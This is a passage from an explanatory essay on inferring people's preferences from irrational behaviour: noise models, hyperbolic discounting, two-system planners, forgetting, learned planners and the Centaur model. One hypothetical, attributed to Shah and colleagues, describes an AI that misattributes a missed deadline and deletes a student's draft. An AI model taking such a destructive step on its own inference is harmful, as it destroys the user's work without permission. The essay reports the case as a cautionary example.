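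More orders of the same kind don't help, and they make the assistant more confident. It would calculate a 95% range for d of roughly −0.81 to −0.01 from 100 mixed orders, and −0.45 to −0.37 from 10,000. The second estimate is more precise, but it describes the person in neither mode. The 40% average is correct only while the mix of modes stays the same. If 80% of orders came from the tempted mode, the true rate would be 58%.

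The assistant could fit lunch and evening orders separately. Both forecasts would be right if the person always deliberates at lunch and is always tempted in the evening. But the model can only describe the change as a change in values, so the assistant would conclude that the person wants doughnuts in the evening, even if those orders are lapses the person regrets.

Evans and colleagues give a similar example in which a simulated character eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows only for noise infers that the character prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as an error. Their own model, which allows for temptation, instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the café. That is hardly conclusive after three meals, and the figure depends on how much noise the model assumes beforehand.

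Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the general problem of "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the AI's data. It could be the day of the week, a passing irrationality or, when an AI pools data from many people, who is choosing. They prove that the standard method of learning preferences ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking can differ from one by average value, because a comparison records which option won but not by how much.

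Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 10. Showing it is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to do that. If the 20% gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, but the comparisons would be the same. The researchers prove that, for this kind of reason, no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

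### Setting β for each type of feedback

People are likely to make more errors with kinds of feedback that are harder to give. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI does better with a separate β for each kind. Earlier researchers had usually left β at 1 or used the same fixed value throughout.

Their main experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of colored tiles, where each color had its own reward. A simulated person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or say when a robot should stop. To estimate β, the researchers gave the person a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and found the β that made that feedback most probable. They then used this β to infer a new, unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

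When the simulated people were noisily rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the people made many mistakes. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. An AI that assumes a high β treats every mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants, and the likelihood of the true reward function after a mistake falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With a low β, the AI is only slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

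Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for people who were shortsighted and for people who paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience. When simulated people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases, where 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is as bad as acting at random. So fitting a parameter meant to describe random error can compensate for a good deal of systematic bias, at least in a small grid.

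Calibrating β did not help with optimism, where people overrate the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting β for an optimist changed from one reward function to another, so a value learned during calibration did not carry over well. In the most extreme cases, no combination of β and reward function reproduced the behavior. When people were severely shortsighted, the noisy-rational model could match their behavior almost perfectly, but it could do so with many different reward functions, and the AI could not tell which was right.

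β also affects which questions an AI should ask. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person chooses from many more options, but a very error-prone person is likely to choose one that reveals little. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative for such people, and demonstrations for more reliable ones.

They then tested seven real people. They made routes hard to demonstrate by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person did nothing. Fitting β to each person improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and helped even more when the AI chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The study was small, but its results fit the simulations.

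Calibration is harder outside the laboratory. A researcher can tell someone that red tiles are worth 3 points, but cannot make them want a salad exactly twice as much as a doughnut. Even if the person agreed to order as though they did, the resulting β would measure how carefully they follow instructions and reveal very little about how they behave when tempted.

A separate β for each type of feedback also cannot distinguish between a person's modes, because lunch orders and midnight orders are the same type. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection about language models and propose changing β for each judgment. Ghosal and colleagues warn against making robots treat all human behavior as noisily rational, and Chan and colleagues found in simulations that doing so can be worse than inferring nothing.

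### When noise is a fair assumption

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose that each time a person compares options, they misjudge the value of each one by a random amount. If these errors average zero, are independent of one another and follow the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions and with enough data, the standard method ranks the options correctly, even when the errors are large. The guarantee covers only the ranking, so the AI could still be wrong about how much better one option is than another.

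Someone choosing between two similar soups probably comes close to making random errors. They may overrate the tomato today and the lentil tomorrow, but nothing pushes them consistently towards either, and one misjudgment doesn't make the next more likely. If they are also about as accurate at lunch as at midnight, an assistant can average over their mistakes and use the same β at both times. Temptation breaks all of these conditions because it pushes people towards the doughnut every time, may last for several orders in a row, and depends on the hour or on the photographs in the menu.

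Errors also need to be independent across options, which matters when the menu changes. In the noisy-rational model, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and according to the documentation for the statistics program Stata, it depends on the errors being independent across options. Suppose the restaurant adds a second doughnut, identical except for the color of its icing. The model keeps the odds of the healthy meal against each doughnut at 60 to 40, so it predicts that the healthy meal's share will fall from 60% to 43% and that doughnuts will make up the other 57%. But whatever makes the person want one doughnut also makes them want the other, so the two will probably split the original 40%. The assistant's forecast would then be off by 17 points on the new menu, even if it had been exactly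 right on the old one.

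## Modelling particular biases and limits

A researcher can include a particular bias, such as giving in to temptation, in the model of how a person plans, rather than treating every mistake as random noise. When an AI uses this model to infer what the person wants from their choices, it can attribute some choices to the bias and keep them from distorting its estimate.

### Changing one term of the planner

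For someone who acts step by step, a perfect planner satisfies the Bellman equation. It defines the value of a situation as the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ sum over next situations s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′)) ]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from situation s to s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Chan and colleagues built irrational planners by altering one part of this equation at a time. They used simulated people partly because experimenters can't give volunteers a chosen bias.

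Suppose a woman can walk to a café that is open on 60% of evenings. Dinner there is worth 10 to her and finding it closed is worth −4. With γ at 1, going out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, so she should stay in if she has soup worth 5 and go out if she has only toast worth 1.

| Bias | What changes | Value of going out | If she has soup | If she has only toast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.4 | Stays in | Goes out |
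| Optimism (ω = 0.1) | P favors good outcomes | 8.0 | Goes out | Goes out |
| Illusion of control (n = 2) | P favors likely outcomes | 5.7 | Goes out | Goes out |
| Short-sightedness (γ = 0.2) | γ is lower | 0.9 | Stays in | Stays in |
| Loss aversion (c = 2) | r shrinks, and losses count double | 0.15 | Stays in | Stays in |

The optimistic planner multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the value of that outcome) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The woman acts as if the café were open 86% of the time. People with an illusion of control overestimate their power over chance events. The planner for this bias raises each probability to the power n and rescales, which makes the most likely outcome look more certain, here 69%. The loss-averse planner replaces each gain r with log(1 + r) and each loss with −c × log(1 + its size). The 0.15 is therefore on a different scale from the other values,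 and she compares it with 1.79 for the soup and 0.69 for the toast.

Optimism and the illusion of control lead to the same choices in the table, so an AI that had seen only those evenings could not tell which bias she had. The choices differ if she moves near a café that is open only 40% of the time. If she is optimistic, she acts as if it were open 73% of the time and still leaves her soup to go there. Under the illusion of control, she perceives only a 31% chance that it is open, so she stays in with her toast even though going out is worth 1.6. An AI that had assumed the wrong bias would expect the opposite error.

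### Discounting and foresight

Unlike someone with a low γ, who undervalues the future consistently, a hyperbolic discounter changes their mind merely because time passes, as in the earlier choice between $100 and $110. Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. If k is 1 per day, a reward of 10 now is worth 10, while a reward of 15 in two days is worth only 5. Five days earlier, the larger reward is worth more, at 15/8, or 1.88, compared with 10/6, or 1.67. The preference switches three days before the smaller reward, when both are worth 2.5.

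Suppose the 10 is the pleasure of a doughnut and the 15 is the benefit of a healthy meal, which the person feels two days after eating it. They choose the doughnut when ordering for immediate delivery and the healthy meal when ordering five days ahead. A single rule with a fixed k produces both choices, even though the person appears to have two modes, and an assistant that knows the delivery date can predict the choice.

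The formula doesn't specify whether people foresee their own reversals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefits a step after that. With k at 1 per step, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

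A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naive" one buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. All three have the same rewards and the same k, so an AI that knows both still cannot predict what a person will do without knowing how well they foresee their own behavior.

### Inferring what a tempted person wants

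Evans and colleagues built models of naive and sophisticated planners into a program that infers preferences. Alice, a naive planner, sets off for the vegetarian café but ends up at the doughnut shop. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of how much the person values each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their reversals. Alice's route implies that she is either very error-prone or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the doughnut on the way. Beth's detour similarly limits how much she can value the café, given how steeply she discounts.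 If she valued it very little, she would have gone straight to a doughnut shop, and if she valued it very highly, she could have walked past one safely. The detour can also be explained without temptation, if Beth was heading for a noodle shop on her route and didn't know it was closed.

To check whether these inferences were plausible, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same routes. Those who knew the character had gone to the café before said the best explanation was temptation or avoiding it. Without that history, both the people and the program gave more weight to false beliefs and ordinary preferences. For the character who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, 54% of 50 people inferred a preference for the café, close to the program's probability of 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the 54% is not clearly different from an even split. The comparison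 also tests only whether the program reasons like an onlooker. Onlookers can be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on reward inference, show that a model that leaves out hyperbolic discounting can misjudge what a person wants. In their example, a woman has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the task, because a rational person who cared would have done it on the first day. When she finally does it, the model returns roughly to its initial estimate, with all her behaviour explained as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. An assistant using the first model might have stopped reminding her while she still needed reminders.

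Even with the correct planner and unlimited data, an AI may be unable to infer what someone wants. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where each episode must end, a hyperbolic discounter's behavior is compatible with multiple reward functions, and what a person who discounts consistently should do depends on which one is correct.

Suppose a second person in the gym example enjoys owning a membership, which is worth 1 to them, but finds exercising unpleasant, which is worth −1, and gets no benefits from it. If this person is also naive, they value buying at 1 at the start and exercising at −1 at the gym, just like the naive person in the original example. The two people will buy memberships at the same rate and go home at the same rate, even if their choices are noisy. An assistant should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone, but it cannot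 tell from these choices which person is which. It would need other evidence, or an assumption about what people usually want from a gym.

### Two systems and one decision

Another way to model temptation is to give the person two sets of values. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, has the slow system make every decision, but at a cost when it overrides the fast one. In Masatlioglu and Vu's formula, by contrast, either system may decide on its own. The value that Peysakhovich's planner maximizes is

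slow value of the option − ψ × (fast value of the fast system's favorite − fast value of the option)

The number ψ sets how hard self-control is. In his example, the fast system values a doughnut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the slow system values them at −1 and 1. The doughnut therefore scores −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

The fast system also discounts the future more steeply. Suppose ψ is 3, and a day's delay multiplies fast values by 0.6 and slow values by 0.99. For a snack now, the doughnut scores −1 and the smoothie −2. For a snack tomorrow, the smoothie scores −0.81 and the doughnut −0.99. This person eats a doughnut today and, given the chance, commits to a smoothie for tomorrow. Any ψ between 2 and 3.3 produces the same reversal.

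Peysakhovich then placed both snacks on a grid and set ψ to 5. From the far corner, the simulated person walked around the doughnut to reach the kale. The width of the detour depended on how the model calculated the cost of self-control. In one version, the fast system's values were calculated as if the person would eventually get the doughnut, so resisting it carried that cost along the way and the person stayed well clear. In the other, the values took the slow system's plan into account, and the person passed one step from the doughnut.

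To infer the person's goals, Peysakhovich searched for the values of the fast and slow systems that made 50 simulated walks most probable, given the true discount rates. With the correct version of the planner, the best fit was a person whose fast system alone liked doughnuts. With a model of a rational person who has a single set of values, the best fit was a person who liked doughnuts, because people who started close to one ate it. An assistant relying on that result would offer a doughnut to someone who would be better off with nothing.

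The program could also go wrong when it modelled two systems but used the wrong version of the fast one. The version that accounts for the slow system's plan ranked the snacks correctly even on data from the other version. The other version failed on data from the first, much as the rational model had. So knowing that someone struggles with self-control is not always enough to infer what they want.

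"Better off" here means better off by the slow system's values, which Peysakhovich assumes are the person's true ones. He considers this an advantage over hyperbolic discounting, where someone has to decide which day's preferences count. But by assuming this, he also decides which preferences count, and he would be wrong about a person who, on reflection, is glad they had the doughnut.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

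People also fail without being tempted. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that can err in three ways. It may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word. It plans only a few steps ahead, using a rough estimate of how promising each position is, and plans again when those steps run out. It also occasionally takes an action it didn't intend.

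In one task, a player collects a gem from a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. One player opened the first of two doors to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second. Human observers and the new model both inferred that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. A noise-only model shifted toward the yellow gem, because the player could still reach it without a key. In another task, a player stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer". Observers and the new model interpreted this as an attempt at "pear", while the noise-only model favored "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

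The new model's inferences correlated with the average human judgment at 0.87 for the gems (18 people) and 0.86 for the words (27 people). Models that allowed only for mistaken actions did slightly better on gem examples where the player had just taken a few wrong steps. The noise-only model also did well on planning mistakes in the word task, probably because players needed only one or two moves to fix them. The extra detail is therefore most useful for lasting or irreversible mistakes, where help also matters most. Because the researchers designed the mistakes, their results provide little evidence of how often real people make each kind.

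### Inferring how fast someone forgets

In Zhu and colleagues' model, people choose well given what they remember, but their memories fade. To test whether an AI could measure the fading, the researchers simulated users in a T-shaped maze. A user can look into a room to see an object, such as a ball, and must then walk to the junction and turn toward the matching object. At each step, the user loses each memory of the object with probability θ. A memory from a single sighting survives three steps about 22% of the time if θ is 0.4, and less than 3% of the time if θ is 0.7.

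Zhu and colleagues trained a separate planner for each level of forgetting, θ, and each planner adapted to its own memory. With θ at 0, the user looked once and went straight to the right place. At 0.4 the user looked at the object for longer, and at 0.7 they went back to check after forgetting. With no memory at all, the user skipped the room and guessed, since looking would have wasted time.

The AI sees the maze and the user's moves, but not θ or what the user remembers. It uses a method called a nested particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about θ and, for each guess, a set of simulated memories. After every move, it

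- lets each simulated memory fade at its assumed rate;
- works out what someone with that memory would believe about the object;
- calculates how likely that belief makes the move the user actually made;
- gives more weight to the guesses that made the move likely.

Suppose the user goes back to the room, which has a 2% chance of happening with perfect memory but a 40% chance when θ is 0.7. That one move multiplies the odds of the higher rate over perfect memory by 20. The AI can also use the surviving simulated memories to infer what the user probably believes now, so it can estimate both how forgetful they are and whether they have forgotten the ball.

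In simulation, the method's average error in estimating θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was about 0.009 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, it was slow to distinguish a θ of 0.4 from 0.6, because similar rates of forgetting can lead to the same moves. It also took longer to estimate θ for users who acted very randomly.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant rarely interrupted users with good memories. It helped moderately forgetful users more, including with reminders shortly before the turn, and gave more directions to users who would forget a reminder almost at once. An assistant with a noise-only model couldn't choose between these kinds of help, because the model doesn't represent what the user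 has forgotten.

These results depend on the AI knowing how the maze works and having the right kind of memory model, so that only θ is unknown. The same model generated the simulated users' behavior, so the experiment shows that the method can recover θ when its assumptions are true. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real memory is probably more complicated. The simulated users also believed every reminder, but real users may not.

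### When a bias carries over

A model of a bias extrapolates well if it describes the cause of the mistakes and that cause is still present in the new situation. If θ really measures how fast someone forgets, an assistant can use it to predict their mistakes in a maze with a different layout, where a record of their old wrong turns would be useless.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives a similar example from driving. Someone who learned to drive in southern California may not pay attention to ice. The researchers simulated such a driver, who crossed icy patches without planning for a skid, and tried to explain the behavior with ordinary reward inference. They gave the program the true rewards for everything else and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount rate. Even the best-fitting model matched the inattentive driver's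 behavior poorly. Its simulated driver behaved too randomly and sometimes failed to reach the destination. It also mostly crossed one of two icy patches, though the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

When the researchers modeled attention directly, they could recover simulated drivers' biases from about twelve minutes of driving. But in a simpler simulation, a bias toward ignoring parked cars was harder to measure than one toward ignoring traffic cones. Hitting a parked car is so bad that the simulated drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars despite the bias, so their behavior revealed little about it. An AI may therefore have the most trouble learning about the most harmful lapses.

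A formula can also fit behaviour well without identifying its cause. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) compared ordinary choices between earlier and later payments with choices that involved no waiting. Instead of valuing $50 paid in twelve months, for example, people valued $50 shrunk by 4% twelve times and paid immediately. Impatience and temptation could not affect the choices without waiting, yet these showed almost the same hyperbolic pattern. People who made larger errors in one task tended to show a stronger pattern in the other (correlation 0.34). People who were confident that they had chosen well discounted almost consistently, and the pattern grew stronger when the researchers described the payments or delays with complicated expressions.

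So a k estimated from choices about money may partly measure how hard people find the calculation. It could fall if an assistant did the arithmetic for them, and it might not predict at all whether they would eat a doughnut on the counter. The experiments don't rule out real temptation, and Enke and colleagues recommend measuring a genuine preference for immediate money by postponing both payments equally.

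The cause matters for the food assistant too. If a person orders doughnuts at midnight because delivery is fast, then at midnight they should still choose a healthy meal for delivery five days later. If they order doughnuts because they are tired and the photographs catch their eye, they may choose doughnuts for any date. The assistant could check which cause applies by looking at midnight orders for later delivery. These models also usually keep their parameters fixed. In Peysakhovich's model, someone whose ψ is 1 when rested and 4 when tired chooses the smoothie at lunch and the doughnut at midnight, and no single ψ predicts both choices.

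Biases that nobody put in the model are a more serious problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that choosing one particular bias is a big assumption, and that performance can be arbitrarily bad if that assumption is wrong. Researchers can instead model several biases at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates discounting, limited planning, repetition and random lapses together with preferences, although its subjects are language models, not people. Including more biases leaves fewer mistakes unexplained, but it also gives the AI more ways to explain the same choice, so the AI depends more on data that can tell those explanations apart.

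When a mistake is missing from the list, the AI has to attribute it to something the model does contain, which may be noise, one of the listed biases or the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and has to reset them. An AI that has no model of forgetting might infer that the person wants to reset passwords.

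## Learning from data how people decide

A researcher can identify irrational patterns by fitting a flexible model, such as a neural network, to a large record of behavior instead of listing biases. Such a model might capture biases that nobody has named.

### A neural network as the planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An AI that instead attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

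The researchers used a neural network as the planner so that they didn't have to choose a bias in advance. Given a map and the reward on each square, the network outputs the probability of each move. If the rewards are known, a program can adjust the network until its moves match the person's. It can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards on a new map until the moves match again. Those rewards are an estimate of what the person wants there.

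If the program has to learn the planner and the rewards together, it needs a further assumption. Someone who maximizes a reward function behaves exactly like someone who minimizes its opposite, so the program could infer that the person wants everything they avoid. Shah and colleagues tried two solutions. In one, they gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it none but assumed that people are close to rational, so they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before adjusting anything else.

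They tested both versions on twelve simulated people walking around small grids. Six made no random errors: a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and a short-sighted, an overconfident and an underconfident person. The other six were noisy versions of these. To score each method, the researchers calculated how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. Averaging their results separately for the two groups gives:

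| Method | People without noise | Noisy people |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes a perfect planner | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting near rationality | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes rationality | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safest choice when the kind of person was unknown. But for people without noise, it did no better than assuming they planned perfectly, and an exact calculation beat it by nine points, even though five of the six people were biased, because the network was not very good at planning. With the perfect planner, who had no bias to learn, the learned versions collected about 87% of the reward and the exact calculation collected 98%.

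Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed what it gained from learning biases. Their results support this only for people who don't make random errors. When an unbiased person made random errors, the exact calculation collected only 9% of the reward.

Both learned versions also assume that a person plans in the same way in all similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it would fail for someone who deliberates in one task and gives in to temptation in the next. Using the version with known rewards, like calibrating β, is difficult outside the laboratory because researchers rarely know what someone really wants.

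### Language models expect people to be rational

A language model has learned a great deal about people from text, including text about their mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is enough to predict what people choose.

The researchers used choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. They kept 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked language models to predict what a participant would choose. Some models answered immediately and others first reasoned step by step. The researchers then measured how well the predictions correlated with people's actual choices and with the choices of someone who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payout. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and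 0 is no relationship.

| | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | |
| Llama 3 70B, immediate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 70B, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, immediate | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |

With reasoning, the models predicted that people would follow the expected-value rule almost perfectly. This only slightly improved the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices, and it raised the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. The error rose partly because, when reasoning, the models gave the same answer nearly every time, while people usually split between the two gambles. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the choices itself, it was about as rational as when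 it predicted people's choices (0.90). When they asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who takes a guaranteed $5 over a 55% chance of $10 gives up 50 cents on average, but may just dislike risk, which Bayesian rationality allows. So the models overestimated how closely people follow average payouts, but not all of the gap is human error.

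Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what people want from their choices. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For example, taking that candy when two others were offered together is stronger evidence than taking it when it was the only option. With reasoning, GPT-4o produced a ranking that correlated at 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with a rational model's. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the rational model's. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, GPT-4o's ranking still correlated at 0.87 with people's.

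So these language models interpreted other people's choices much as people do, by assuming the chooser was rational. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why simulated people can seem convincing even when real people would behave differently. The shared assumption also makes errors hard to catch. If an assistant infers from a doughnut order that the customer wanted a doughnut, a human reviewer who makes the same assumption will probably approve the inference.

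The models in that study date from 2024. Experiments in 2026 used different tasks, so they don't directly update the 0.94, but they suggest that reasoning still makes models less like people in some respects. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering made choices closer to expected utility, with little loss aversion. They also valued something less once they owned it, whereas people usually value it more, and they almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning and conversational models on risky choices and also reports systematic differences between models and people.

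*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 31B was about as accurate as people. The two stronger models' answers matched people's less closely, so an AI that assumed people would answer as it does could get worse at predicting them as it got better at reasoning.

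A model could in principle reason well and still predict other people's mistakes. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) came closer to testing this ability. Six models each simulated 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments and then updated their views on three topics. When the models were given a person's real starting view, five of the six showed no consistent error in one direction. When they had to infer the starting view from the person's demographics and personality, all six failed. The simulated people also changed their views more often than the real people did, but by less. An assistant with a record of its user's actual views and choices should therefore do better than one that works from a demographic and personality profile.

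### Training a model on human choices

A more direct approach is to train a language model on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built such a model, Centaur, from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 psychology experiments in words and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama further to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

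To test it, they calculated how much probability each model gave to the choices people actually made. Their measure averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which can be converted back into typical percentages:

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialized psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
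| Familiar kind of task, three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

In the first test, Centaur beat existing models that psychologists had built for particular kinds of task in all but one experiment. The other three tests were increasingly unlike the training data. In the second, people played a learning game about magic carpets, while the versions in Psych-101 were about spaceships. In the third, people learned by trial and error which of three options gave the highest reward. The specialized model did only slightly better than guessing, which would give 33%. Psych-101 had experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three, so Centaur had to interpolate more than extrapolate. The fourth test, on logical reasoning, was much less like the training data, because the researchers had deliberately excluded such experiments.

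Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In a game where players choose between two options with uncertain payoffs, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. It also tried the less familiar option about as much as people did. In another test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to human behavior.

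These results are much stronger evidence of generalization than a good fit to one experiment. But every choice in Psych-101 comes from an experiment, so a model trained on it gets very little data about choices people make in everyday life, such as ordering food at midnight.

### What Centaur may have learned

Some critics argue that Centaur's forecasts depend too heavily on patterns in people's previous choices. Suppose someone orders a healthy meal for 50 days and then a doughnut for 50 days. A rule that predicts the same order as yesterday will be wrong only once. But if the rule has to generate the orders itself, starting from a healthy meal, it will never produce a doughnut.

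Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this weakness. In one task, the first of two options paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds reversed after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a standard learning model's next choice better than the original Llama did. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Since the choices it predicted weren't human, this test is better evidence of whether Centaur can adapt than of how closely it matches people.

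Namazova and colleagues used human data for a game that Binz and colleagues had also tested, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. They found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration, but they compared average scores and an estimated exploration parameter. Namazova and colleagues looked instead at how often players made the best choice as the game progressed. Both findings could be correct, because a model can match an average without matching the pattern over time.

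In a third task, which was not in Centaur's training data, players had to sort cards by an unstated rule that changed without warning. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did, and a specialized model predicted people better and played more like them. This is a bad sign for predicting someone who has modes, because a model that relies on the last few choices can do well while a mode lasts but will keep predicting the old mode for a while after it ends.

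Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four, and did so again when the researchers replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. When it saw only a list of past choices, with no instructions and no description of what had happened, it beat the specialized models on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the tasks.

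The test with the letter J is weaker evidence than it looks, because the record that follows the order shows that the person didn't always choose J. A good predictor of that person would ignore the order too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it used them to some extent. The list of past choices is stronger evidence, because it contains nothing about what the person was trying to do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports a similar result, and also reports that Centaur did worse than specialized models on other tasks when the history of choices was removed.

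Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. An AI that used Centaur to predict what a user will remember could therefore be badly wrong.

Other critics object to treating a predictor as a theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behavior without cognition because it offers no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing behavior shows that a model shares the underlying mental process. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structure of proteins without modeling how they fold. But AlphaFold's users can check its structures against new measurements,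 whereas an AI that relies on Centaur in an untested situation has no such check.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) provides some newer evidence in Centaur's favor. AI agents developed theories of decision-making from experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments that the agents had not used, and found that theories built this way can carry over to people. Binz has suggested using Centaur in a similar way, to try out experiments and ideas before testing them on people. This is safer than acting directly on Centaur's forecasts, because researchers check the ideas before relying on them.

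### The same errors for different reasons

A model can make mistakes as often as people do but make different kinds of mistakes. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to identify the 90% button.

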